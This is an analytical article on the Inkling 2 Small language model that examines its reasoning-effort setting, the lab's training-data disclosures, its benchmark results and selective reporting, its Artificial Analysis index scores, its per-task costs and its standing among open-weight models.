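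When the fixed penalty is 0.05 per thousand tokens, the penalty for an attempt of more than 20,000 tokens exceeds the reward for a correct answer. The model then scores higher by stopping early, even if it would eventually have succeeded. At low effort, it may therefore give up on hard tasks as well as answer easy ones briefly.

*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes an earlier approach that also trades accuracy against length but fixes the balance during training. It produced a family of models with different levels of efficiency, and substantially reduced the computation used by two open-weight reasoning models while keeping most of their accuracy. With Inkling's method, one model covers the whole range, and a user can change the setting from one request to the next.

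The token penalty also made the first Inkling's reasoning terser over the course of RL. The model dropped grammatical words, though the company says its reasoning stayed comprehensible and the final answers were unaffected. The reward did not specify this style, but words that added nothing to the answer still increased the penalty, so training gradually removed them.

The effort setting relies on a learned tendency and doesn't impose a limit on reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a higher number doesn't guarantee a longer or more accurate response in any single case, and that even 0.0 doesn't strictly prevent reasoning. ToPo-ToPo's instructions instead describe "none" as turning reasoning off. Thinking Machines Lab's account is more reliable and fits how the setting works. A separate limit on output tokens does cut the model off, so a user who raises the effort may also have to raise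 that limit to keep the answer from stopping partway.

### What the effort sweeps showed

To measure the trade-off, Thinking Machines Lab ran effort sweeps, repeating each benchmark at different effort settings and plotting accuracy against the average number of tokens. The benchmarks were Terminal-Bench 2.1, Humanity's Last Exam and IFBench, which tests instruction following. Developers can use the curves to see how many more tokens an extra point of accuracy requires.

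Thinking Machines Lab reported that Inkling matched Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Ultra on Terminal-Bench with a third as many tokens. For Inkling-Small, the lab also plotted accuracy against estimated computation, which accounts for the model's fewer active parameters. Inkling-Small outperformed Inkling on Humanity's Last Exam at every effort level.

The comparison within the Inkling family is stronger evidence than the comparison with competitors, because it includes a whole curve for each model. The company showed competing models only at their default settings, so Nemotron might have reached nearly the same score with fewer tokens at a lower setting. The published benchmark tables for Inkling use an effort of 0.99, while the default is 0.9, so they don't show how the model performs at its default setting.

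The launch post for Inkling 2 Small confirms that the model has variable effort, but explains it in less detail than the first generation's documentation, which covers the system message, the 0-to-1 scale and the varying token penalty. The company may well have kept these, since customers' software already relies on them. But the first generation's curves don't apply to the new model, because it writes about 150,000 tokens per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with 37,000 for Inkling-Small.

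Park found in the source code of Tinker's example library that Inkling 2 Small has a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. By his count, the same Korean text took about 31% more tokens than with Inkling-Small. The difference may be smaller or larger in English, but a thousand tokens no longer represent the same amount of text in both models.

### What the company has not disclosed

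Park found that neither the launch post nor the model card mentions the new tokenizer, although it affects what every Korean user pays. The largest gap is in the information about training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* describes the company's general practices, not any particular model. It names no datasets and gives the amount only as "trillions of tokens", some of them synthetic. According to the document, the data may include copyrighted content and personal information, and the company began collecting data in 2025 and may remove duplicates and low-quality items.

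Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in this document when the first Inkling came out, and called the model card "much shorter than I've come to expect from US AI labs". The AI Accountability Lab (2026), a research group in Dublin, made a more systematic assessment of a separate document, the public summary of training data that the company had published for Inkling using a standard template. It gave the summary a C+ for both transparency (67%) and usefulness (71%), mainly because the summary gave general descriptions where the template encourages detail. The part on data collected from websites scored lowest, with 57% for transparency and 40% for usefulness, while the part on data processing scored 100% for transparency. These grades measure how informative the summary is, not whether the data was good or lawfully obtained.

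The second generation came with more detail about RL. The July post gave the number of rollouts for the first Inkling but not the number of GPUs or days, so readers couldn't calculate a rate. Less information seems to have been published about pre-training. For the first Inkling, the company gave a total of 45 trillion tokens and said that an initial round of fine-tuning had used synthetic answers from other open-weight models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Park's and TrustList's accounts of the new model include no token total and no new information about where its pre-training or fine-tuning data came from.

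A company can disclose more about its training data without publishing it. In its report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI (2026) lists books, academic papers and news among its sources. It also states that it used no text generated by language models and no open-source training datasets in pre-training, and that it removed common machine-learning test material from the data. A statement about test material would be useful for Inkling 2 Small. If benchmark questions and their answers were in the training data, the model could score well partly from memory, and outsiders cannot reliably detect this from the weights.

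## The developer's own benchmark results

Thinking Machines Lab published its results for Inkling 2 Small in the launch post and the model card. The launch post begins with coding and "autoresearch", in which an agent does parts of AI research, such as training another model. It compares Inkling 2 Small with four other open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and Meta's Muse Spark Open.

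| Benchmark | Inkling 2 Small | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 25.4% | 28.5% | 17.3% | 14.2% | 7.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 72.1% | 77.0% | 68.5% | 63.4% | 60.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 86.3% | – | 88.2% | – | 82.4% |
| Vibe Code Bench 1.1 | 81.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 30.8% | 76.2% |
| PostTrainBench 1.2 | 31.9% | 30.5% | 31.5% | 36.8% | – |
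| Terminal Bench Science 0.1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 1.9% |

Inkling 2 Small comes second in four of the six rows and third in the other two. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads four of the five rows where it has a score. Inkling 2 Small beats Muse Spark Open in every row where both have scores, and it beats Kimi K3 in three rows and trails it in three.

### What the coding tests ask for

SWE-bench Pro gives an agent a copy of an existing software project and a description of a fault or a missing feature. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. DeepSWE, another test of agentic coding, also measures the share of tasks a model resolves. In Vibe Code Bench, a model must build a complete web application from only a written description.

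FrontierCode applies a stricter standard. Cognition, the coding company that built it, grades each change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Code that works can still fail if it repeats something the project already has or ignores the project's conventions.

This standard separates the models much more clearly. Inkling 2 Small is only four points ahead of Muse Spark Open on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, but it scores more than three times as much on FrontierCode. It is slightly behind Kimi K3 on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard and eight points ahead on FrontierCode. Either the grader agent used in training or better coding data could have produced this pattern. Memorized answers are a less likely explanation, because Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October, nine days before the launch of Inkling 2 Small, so any tasks new to that version had little time to reach the training data.

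GLM-5.3-Flash trails Inkling 2 Small by 51 points on Vibe Code Bench, but by only nine on DeepSWE. It may be bad at building whole applications, or the test setup may have suited it poorly, since an application that doesn't start will fail nearly every check, however good the rest of its code is. The table alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the Vibe Code Bench gap is weak evidence of a large difference in general coding ability.

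The benchmarks in the last two rows test research work. PostTrainBench gives an agent a base language model, which has only been pre-trained, and limited GPU time. The agent has to choose data, then write and run the training code, and its score depends on how well the resulting model performs. Inkling 2 Small, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash score within 1.4 points of one another, and GLM-5.3-Flash scores about five points higher.

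Terminal Bench Science consists of scientific computing tasks that the agent carries out through typed commands. All five models fail most of them. Inkling 2 Small succeeds on about 6%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 13%. The benchmark is at version 0.1, so its developers may still change the tasks.

### How much a single task counts

The results on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard look more precise than they are. Thinking Machines Lab gives the number of tasks in its post on Inkling 2 Mini: the Hard set has 51. One task is therefore worth almost two percentage points, and the scores convert easily into tasks solved:

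- Kimi K3: 45 of 51, or 88.2%
- Inkling 2 Small: 44 of 51, or 86.3%
- Muse Spark Open: 42 of 51, or 82.4%

All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so each model probably attempted each task only once. Averaging over several attempts would usually give a fractional number of tasks.

Kimi K3 solved one more task than Inkling 2 Small. Another run could easily reverse the order, because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next. If the two models had different results on seven tasks, for example, Kimi K3 would have solved four of them and Inkling 2 Small the other three, which is as even a split as seven coin tosses can produce.

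The choice of tasks also adds uncertainty. If the 51 tasks were a random sample of similar work, a model that solved 44 of them could plausibly have a true success rate between about 74% and 93%, a range that includes all three models' scores. The row shows that all three can do most of this kind of work, but it doesn't establish which is best.

### PMPP-Hard

The most detailed result in the launch post comes from PMPP-Hard, a benchmark of kernel optimization. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, for example to multiply two matrices, and optimizing it means making it faster without changing its results. Kernels account for most of the time a GPU spends on training or running a language model, so faster ones reduce the cost of both. An agent can optimize a kernel by measuring its speed, changing how it divides the work or moves data through memory, then checking the results and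 measuring again.

PMPP-Hard has 69 tasks. Each model made four independent attempts, with a budget of ten hours. Thinking Machines Lab reported the average number of tasks solved per attempt for nine models:

| Model | Average solved, of 69 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 91% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 60.5 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 55.75 | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.25 | 80% |
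| Inkling 2 Small | 54.25 | 79% |
| GLM 5.3 | 52.5 | 76% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 50.25 | 73% |
| GLM 5.2 | 42 | 61% |

Inkling 2 Small ranks sixth, nearly nine tasks behind GPT-6 Astra and four ahead of Mistral Large 4. The models ranked fourth to sixth are so close that their order means little. Making four attempts reduces some of the effect of chance within a run, but all four use the same 69 tasks, so a slightly different set could change the order.

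The company also counted how many tasks each model solved in at least one of its four attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 63, the same as its average, so it must have solved the same 63 tasks every time and failed the same six. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 60 but solved 64 at least once. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 55.25 but solved 62 at least once, so a typical attempt failed almost seven tasks that the model solved in another attempt. Running that model several times and keeping the fastest correct kernel would give noticeably better results than its average suggests.

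Another measure takes speed into account. The company plotted the average number of tasks solved against elapsed time and calculated the area under the curve, in task-hours. A task solved after one hour adds nine task-hours to the total, because it counts as solved for the remaining nine, and a task solved at the very end adds almost nothing. The maximum is 690 task-hours, for a model that solves all 69 tasks immediately. If N is the average number solved and A is the area, the average time to solve a task is

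t = 10 − A / N

Inkling 2 Small has an area of about 494 task-hours, or roughly 53 minutes per solved task, compared with about 60 minutes for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 100 minutes for Claude Opus 5.5. Opus solved almost six more tasks than Inkling 2 Small but has nearly the same area, at 500 task-hours, because it took longer over them. Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were faster and more successful, taking about 21 and 13 minutes per solved task, respectively.

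These times depend on the speed of the provider's servers as well as on the model, and the provider can change that speed at any time. The number of tasks solved depends less on server speed, especially with a time limit as long as ten hours.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, the far smaller Inkling 2 Mini comes close to Inkling 2 Small's score on PMPP-Hard. The gap is much wider on DeepSWE, where Mini scores 48.2% and Small scores 72.1%. PMPP-Hard may therefore depend more on reasoning and repeated measurement than on the broad knowledge that a larger model can store. Someone who mainly wants faster kernels may benefit little from Inkling 2 Small's extra size.

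### Results that appear only in the model card

The launch post and the model card each contain an overall results table in the same format. Park found that the model card's longer table includes 17 rows that the launch post leaves out. Two of them are coding benchmarks on which Inkling 2 Small scores below both GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It scores 13.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 82.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

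The omission affects the comparison with GLM-5.3-Flash most. In the launch post's coding table, Inkling 2 Small beats that model in four of the five rows they share. With the two omitted rows from the model card included, it leads in four of seven. The comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changes less, because DeepSeek was already ahead in most rows.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is correct. Suppose two equally good models each win ten of twenty benchmarks. If one developer publishes its model's ten wins and only two of its losses, that model appears to win ten of twelve. Readers can't detect this from the published table alone.

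Thinking Machines Lab's selection is much milder than that. The launch post links to the model card, so the weaker scores were public from the start. The post also includes some unflattering results, such as the 5.7% on Terminal Bench Science and a coding table in which the company's model never comes first. Still, many people will read only the launch post, and they would get a somewhat better impression of the model's coding than the full results support.

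The Terminal-Bench 4.0 result matters more than the other omitted coding result. The benchmark covers many kinds of work, such as configuring a server or repairing a broken program, so a low score may reveal weaknesses that tests of code changes miss. The company tested the first Inkling on Terminal-Bench 2.1, whose scores aren't comparable with those from version 4.0.

SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks, is a poor measure of how much Inkling 2 Small has improved at coding. Its score corresponds to 411 solved tasks, but the first-generation Inkling-Small had already solved 401, or 80.2%, according to Thinking Machines Lab's model card for it. A gain of ten tasks seems small next to the rise from 5% to 25% that Artificial Analysis measured between the same two models on FrontierCode 2.0. A model that already solves four-fifths of a benchmark has less room to improve, and some of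 the remaining tasks may be faulty or ambiguous.

The extra rows Park lists also cover other kinds of work. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, mainly tests knowledge and reasoning. BrowseComp requires an agent to keep searching the web for hard-to-find facts and to recognize the right answer. AutomationBench tests agentic work outside programming.

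### Who ran the tests

The tables combine results from different sources. The Intelligence Index score comes from Artificial Analysis. Park gives the unrounded figures from the company's table as 30.6 for Inkling 2 Small and 32.6 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the coding table, the company marks the highest "reported" score in each row and leaves some cells empty. This suggests the company took at least some rivals' scores from published results instead of running every model itself.

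If so, differences in test conditions could explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the 0.4 points between Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3 on PostTrainBench. The 17.8-point gap between Inkling 2 Small and Muse Spark Open on FrontierCode is much harder to explain this way.

PMPP-Hard is probably the fairest comparison in the launch post, because the company says it gave all nine models the same tasks, number of attempts and time budget. Even so, the company may be better at setting up its own model than a competitor's.

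Two of the scores have outside support. Artificial Analysis reports 25% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which match the company's 25.4% and 13.1% when rounded. These scores include one of the model's better results and one of its worst, so the company doesn't seem to have inflated its strong scores.

The company tested the first Inkling above the default reasoning effort. If it did the same for Inkling 2 Small, customers who keep the default may get somewhat lower accuracy than the tables show, along with shorter and cheaper answers.

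### Demonstrations of visual work

The launch post also shows examples of Inkling 2 Small's work. The company says the model can use visual feedback to improve websites, games and 3D designs. The model writes code, the harness runs it and returns a picture of the result, and the model checks the picture for faults and changes the code. The picture might show, for example, a road running through a building, an error that would be hard to find by reading the code.

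In one demonstration, the model built a city simulator in which the player starts with a single road and must manage power, budgets and emergencies. The simulator's code generates every building, texture and car, with no ready-made artwork. In another demonstration, the model used the 3D program Blender to make an animated film of origami cranes landing in a hand-drawn valley. A third demonstration turns a map into a walk through a floor plan.

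The most demanding is a PC emulator written from scratch in Python, which imitates a computer's hardware closely enough to start a real Linux system. It is easier to judge than the others because an emulator that handles even one common processor instruction wrongly will usually crash before Linux starts, whereas a city simulator can look good in a short video and still have many faults.

The company chose all four examples, and the captions don't state how many attempts or how much human guidance each one took. The caption for the crane film mentions later improvements to the water and a chimney, so the published version wasn't the first. The demonstrations are good evidence that the model can produce such work at least once. Blind comparisons such as DesignArena's are more useful for judging how often it does so and whether people prefer its designs to those of other models.

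### Limitations the company states

Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that Inkling 2 Small lacks audio input and is less polished in chat. The coding benchmarks don't measure chat quality because they grade only the finished work. A model can score well by fixing a program correctly, even if its explanation of the fix is clumsy or long-winded. Someone who wants an assistant for everyday questions would do better to try the model in conversation than to rely on its coding scores.

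## Artificial Analysis's independent tests

Artificial Analysis tested Inkling 2 Small on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine benchmarks, and published a score of 31 on launch day. This is the headline score in the launch post. Artificial Analysis presumably had early access from Thinking Machines Lab, but it chose the tasks, harnesses and graders itself and uses the same ones for other models.

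### How the index works

The current version, 5.0.1, covers knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and gives each category a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis lists these benchmarks in its methodology:

| Benchmark | Weight | Tasks × attempts | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 × 1 | Produce business documents from large sets of files |
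| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 × 1 | Carry out workflows across simulated business apps |
| GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 × 5 | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 × 3 | Make changes to real open-source projects |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 × 3 | Complete computing tasks through typed commands |
| Terminal Bench Science 0.1 | 15% | 70 × 3 | Carry out scientific research tasks in the same way |
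| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 × 5 | Solve research-level physics problems |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | Answer very hard academic questions |

Grading differs by benchmark. On the two Terminal-Bench tests, an attempt passes only if the finished work passes every check. On HLE-Diamond, another language model compares each answer with the official one. FrontierCode combines tests with a list of criteria that a language model applies. An attempt there scores zero if it fails any essential check or if a scanner finds that the agent looked up the solution. Other attempts can earn partial credit, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that a quarter of the code changes were perfect.

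AutomationBench-AA also gives partial credit, but an agent scores zero if it breaks a guardrail, which is a condition it had to leave intact. Programs check the objectives and guardrails after the agent finishes. Suppose the task is to update four customer records without emailing anyone. An agent that updates three records and sends no email scores 75%, while one that updates all four but sends an email scores zero.

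AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating from pairwise comparisons, which the index converts to the same scale as its other scores. It subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and caps the result between 0 and 1. Inkling 2 Small's rating of 1527 becomes about 0.51, or 51%.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on 27 October and gave 60% of the weight to benchmarks with private questions or answers. These benchmarks are useful for judging Inkling 2 Small because Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed little about its training data. If the model had memorized answers, it should do unusually well on the public benchmarks, which are GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench tests. But its Terminal-Bench scores are among its lowest, and its largest gains over Inkling-Small are on private benchmarks.

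### The score of 31

Inkling 2 Small scores 30.6 before rounding, level with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at high reasoning effort and 18 points above Inkling-Small. When version 5 of the index launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 at maximum effort, and newer models have since scored higher.

The first generation's July scores aren't comparable with Inkling 2 Small's 31, because they come from an older and easier version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reported those scores as 40 for Inkling-Small and 41 for Inkling. On version 5, Artificial Analysis gives Inkling-Small 10 at its lower effort setting and 13 at the higher one, and the 18-point gain is measured from the 13.

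Inkling-Small hadn't changed. Its July index score benefited from results of 89% on GPQA Diamond and 49% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but Artificial Analysis has since removed both tests from the index. It also replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Inkling-Small had scored 55%, with version 4.0, on which it scores 0.5% at the lower effort setting. Raschka (2026) keeps scores from different versions of the index separate in his gallery of model designs because of such changes.

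Effort settings also make scores within version 5 harder to compare. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, a wider gap than between Inkling 2 Small and Inkling-Small. Artificial Analysis gives an effort level for Gemini 3.8 Flash but none for Inkling 2 Small, so Inkling 2 Small might score higher or lower at a different setting.

### Where the gain came from

Artificial Analysis reports the results for both models on six of the ten scores that make up the index (AA-Omniscience contributes two). Multiplying each improvement by its weight gives its contribution to the gain:

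| Component | Weight | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase, converted | 15% | 21% | 51% | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 5% | 25% | 3.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 5% | 46% | 2.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 12% | 29% | 1.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding hallucination | 5% | 39% | 73% | 1.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 32% | 34% | 0.2 |

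These six account for about 13 of the 18 points. More than half of the total gain comes from the first three, in which the model works as an agent over many steps. This fits its training, which emphasized long agentic tasks, though Raschka cautions that it's impossible to tell from an index score which design or training choice caused an improvement.

The AutomationBench-AA score rose the most, from 5% to 46%, but it has little effect on the index because of its low weight. This score may matter more than the overall one to someone who wants a model to move information between a sales database and a spreadsheet. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best model when version 5 launched, scored 78%.

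HLE-Diamond is a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. The models answer without tools. Inkling-Small scored 12%. Thinking Machines Lab reported 31.6% on the original exam, but the questions are different, so the two scores don't conflict. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with images, a type that the text-only version of the original exam leaves out.

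Inkling 2 Small apparently scored 56% on the full set of 70 CritPt v2 physics problems, up from 34% for Inkling-Small. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65%. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of those problems in its index, leaving out the ones that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts.

The published figures imply that Inkling 2 Small did worse on those 40. Its known scores on the other benchmarks, including the 5.7% that Thinking Machines Lab reports for Terminal Bench Science, contribute about 25.9 points. A CritPt score of 56% would add 5.6, for a total of 31.5, which is above 30.6 even before counting GDP.pdf. If the model scored between 8% (Inkling-Small's result at the lower effort setting) and 33% (the best score when version 5 launched) on GDP.pdf, its CritPt score would be roughly 30% to 43%.

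Science is therefore one of its weak areas. Raschka also calculates a score for each category. The same method gives Inkling 2 Small about 40 for general knowledge, 20 for coding and between 15 and 21 for science. Its score for knowledge work is in the 40s. The overall score of 31 would be little help to a laboratory choosing a model to run simulations.

Results also differ widely within the coding category. Inkling 2 Small scores 25% on FrontierCode, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 at medium effort, but only 13% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Sonnet scores 30%. Both gaps are probably too wide to be due to chance. FrontierCode consists entirely of changes to existing projects, the kind of work Thinking Machines Lab emphasized in training. Terminal-Bench also covers system administration, data processing, security and model training.

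The test conditions may also contribute. In Artificial Analysis's Terminal-Bench runs, the harness keeps the full history, but during RL, Inkling 2 Small could use compaction, which shortens the history, once a task exceeded 256,000 tokens. The model writes so much that it could exceed that length or run out of time. Rerunning the benchmark with compaction would show whether its absence makes a difference.

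### Factual knowledge and declining to answer

AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. If C, I, P and D are the numbers of responses in those four groups, and N is the total, the measures are

accuracy = C / N

attempt rate = (C + I + P) / N

hallucination rate = I / (I + P + D)

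net score = 100 × (C − I) / N

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly, which also include those it declined to answer or got partly right. A rate of 27% therefore doesn't mean that 27% of all the model's answers are wrong.

Accuracy rose only from 32% for Inkling-Small to 34% for Inkling 2 Small, while the attempt rate fell from 77% to 53%. The hallucination rate fell from 61% to 27%, and the net score rose from −9 to 16. In terms of 100 typical questions, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

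| Response | Inkling-Small | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 32 | 34 |
| Incorrect | 41 | 18 |
| Partly correct | 4 | 1 |
| Declined | 23 | 47 |
| Net score | −9 | 16 |

The net score rose by 25 points, 2 from more correct answers and 23 from fewer wrong ones. By this measure, the new model has only slightly more knowledge, but it declines to answer about twice as often.

Inkling 2 Small's score of 16 suggests that, besides declining more often than Inkling-Small, it is much better at recognizing questions it would get wrong. If Inkling-Small had skipped questions at random until it was attempting only 53 of 100, it would have had about 22 right and 28 wrong, for a net score of −6. To reach 15, it would have had to skip 24 questions that it was going to get wrong. When Inkling 2 Small does answer, it is right about 64% of the time, up from 42% for Inkling-Small.

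This is an improvement for users, who can look up an answer the model declines to give but may not notice a wrong one. About a third of the answers it gives on these questions are still wrong, so what it says about obscure facts needs checking. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have slightly higher net scores, at 23 and 19.

The small rise in accuracy is surprising because Inkling 2 Small has more than twice as many parameters as Inkling-Small, and larger models usually store more facts. Part of the explanation may be that declined questions count as misses, including some that the model would have answered correctly if it had guessed. The original Inkling, which is larger still, scored 40% in July on an earlier set of questions. Inkling-Small's accuracy barely changed between the two sets, so the original Inkling probably still has the broadest knowledge in the family.

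The Intelligence Index gives accuracy a 10% weight and 100% minus the hallucination rate a 5% weight, rather than using the net score. A model that declined every question would get no points for accuracy but all five for avoiding hallucination. Inkling 2 Small is far from that extreme, but it gained 1.7 index points from hallucinating less and only 0.2 from higher accuracy.

### Tokens and cost

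Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens per index task, four times as many as Inkling-Small's 37,000. Gemini 3.8 Flash writes about 99,000 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 31,000. The new tokenizer may account for some of the difference between the two Inkling models. But even if it used 31% more tokens for English, as Park found for Korean, Inkling 2 Small would still write about three times as much text as Inkling-Small.

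Longer reasoning can improve a model's score, so it may account for some of the 18-point gain. Inkling-Small's higher effort setting used 2.3 times as many tokens as its lower one and scored three points higher. At that rate, a fourfold increase in tokens might have added about five points, so length alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

The cost per task rose almost sixfold, from $0.20 to $1.18. At $1.00 per million output tokens, the 150,000 tokens that Inkling 2 Small writes per task cost about $0.15. The other $1.03, or 87% of the total, must be for input.

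Input costs this much because an agent reads the same text many times. At each step, the harness sends the model the whole history of the task, including earlier commands and their results. If each of 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the history ends at 200,000 tokens, but the total the model has read is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20.1 million tokens

Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples this total. Artificial Analysis allows up to 500 steps on AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0, and 1,000 on Terminal Bench Science, so the total can grow considerably.

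The server can cache its calculations for text it has already processed, and Tinker charges $0.03 per million tokens for this cached input instead of the usual $0.30. In the example, 200,000 tokens are new and 19.9 million are cached, so the input costs about $0.66, compared with about $6 without caching.

At the same prices, an input cost of $1.03 on the real tasks would pay for 3.4 million tokens if none were cached and 34 million if all were. With 90% cached, it would pay for about 18 million, or 120 times as many tokens as the model writes.

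The published method supports this explanation. To calculate cost per task, Artificial Analysis multiplies new input, cached input and output tokens by their prices, then weights the benchmarks as in the index. The weighting matters because a factual question takes one step and costs very little, while a long coding task can cost several dollars.

The output token figures appear to use the same weighting. Inkling-Small generated 71.6 million output tokens over about 6,400 attempts in the whole index, a simple average of about 11,000 per attempt. The published figure of 37,000 is much higher, as expected if long agentic tasks count for more. Comparing the $0.15 output cost directly with the $1.18 total is therefore reasonable.

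Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) provides another check. Inkling 2 Mini writes 152,000 tokens per task, almost the same number as Inkling 2 Small, and all its token prices are half those of Inkling 2 Small. Its cost per task is also half, at $0.59, including about $0.08 for output. Input makes up 87% of the cost for both models.

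The cost per task depends partly on the provider's caching. Artificial Analysis calculates it using the typical share of input that each provider serves from its cache, measured over time, instead of the share in the original test. If Tinker's caching became more or less effective, the cost would change even if the model and its prices stayed the same. A customer can also reduce the cost through context compaction.

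Artificial Analysis describes Inkling 2 Small as cheaper than several models with similar scores, and reports costs of $7.77 per task for Gemini 3.8 Flash and $10.02 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The Sonnet figure is surprisingly high for a model that produces so little output at medium effort. It is almost equal to the $10.04 Artificial Analysis reported for the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

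Other models offer better value on the index. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at maximum effort for $1.27. GPT-6 Luna scored 28, three points below Inkling 2 Small, for $0.15. A customer who just wants a capable hosted model at a low price therefore has better options. Inkling 2 Small makes more sense for someone who needs to fine-tune the model or run it on their own hardware.

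## Where it stands among open-weight models

The highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index are closed, so customers can't run them on their own hardware. Because most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, Artificial Analysis highlighted Inkling 2 Small's rank among non-Chinese open-weight models when it launched.

### The ranking outside China

On 5 November, Artificial Analysis wrote that the planned release of the weights would make Inkling 2 Small "the highest-scoring open weights model developed outside China". The claim covered only Artificial Analysis's own index and that day's rankings, and it did not come true until the weights were released about a week later.

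One of the main rivals was Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and also reads text and images, according to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026). Mistral previewed the model on 6 October and published its weights on 29 October. The company called it the best open model built in the West, according to Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026).

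Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the Artificial Analysis index, about five points more than Mistral's Large 4 at high reasoning effort. *Mistral*, Artificial Analysis' page on that company's models, gives Large 4 a score of 26 at high effort and 23 at medium. The preview of Large 4 had scored 25. In the three weeks before the full release, Mistral gave the model more RL, which it says raised the Terminal-Bench 4.0 score from 28% to 41%. That test makes up 10% of the index, so the gain of 13 percentage points would add 1.3 index points, enough to explain the rise from 25 to 26.

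Inkling 2 Small has an Apache 2.0 licence, whereas Mistral planned to release Large 4 under a custom licence, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* reports that Large 4's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, also had an Apache 2.0 licence. Many companies' lawyers already know Apache 2.0, but they would have to review a custom licence before anyone could use the model.

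If the ranking is right, Meta's Muse Spark Open and the open models from Google and Nvidia also scored below 31. Western open models had been further behind in the spring. On 30 April, Chinese models held the top ten open-weight places in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best non-Chinese models were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

### Other measures

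Inkling 2 Small also beats Mistral Large 4 on FrontierCode 2.0, scoring 25.4% to the 19.7% Mistral reports. Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab give identical scores for two other models on this benchmark, so they probably used the same published results. Mistral says Large 4 leads all open models on the test, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 19.3%. But two days earlier, Artificial Analysis had reported 28% for a newer version of the DeepSeek model, so Mistral's figure is probably for an older one.

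Mistral Large 4 leads on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 41%, compared with 13% for Inkling 2 Small and 6% for Muse Spark Open. The Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open results come from a different Artificial Analysis index, for coding agents, which may use a different harness, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 28-point gap. Someone who wants an agent to configure servers or repair broken installations has good reason to try Mistral's model first, despite its lower overall score. Inkling 2 Small has a slight lead on the GPU programming tasks of PMPP-Hard.

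People's preferences can also differ from the index rankings. In blind comparisons by Surge Code, graders preferred Mistral Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts and to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's on 56%, although both Chinese models have higher index scores. Mistral chose to publish these results, and Inkling 2 Small wasn't in the comparison, so they don't show whether people would prefer it to Mistral Large 4.

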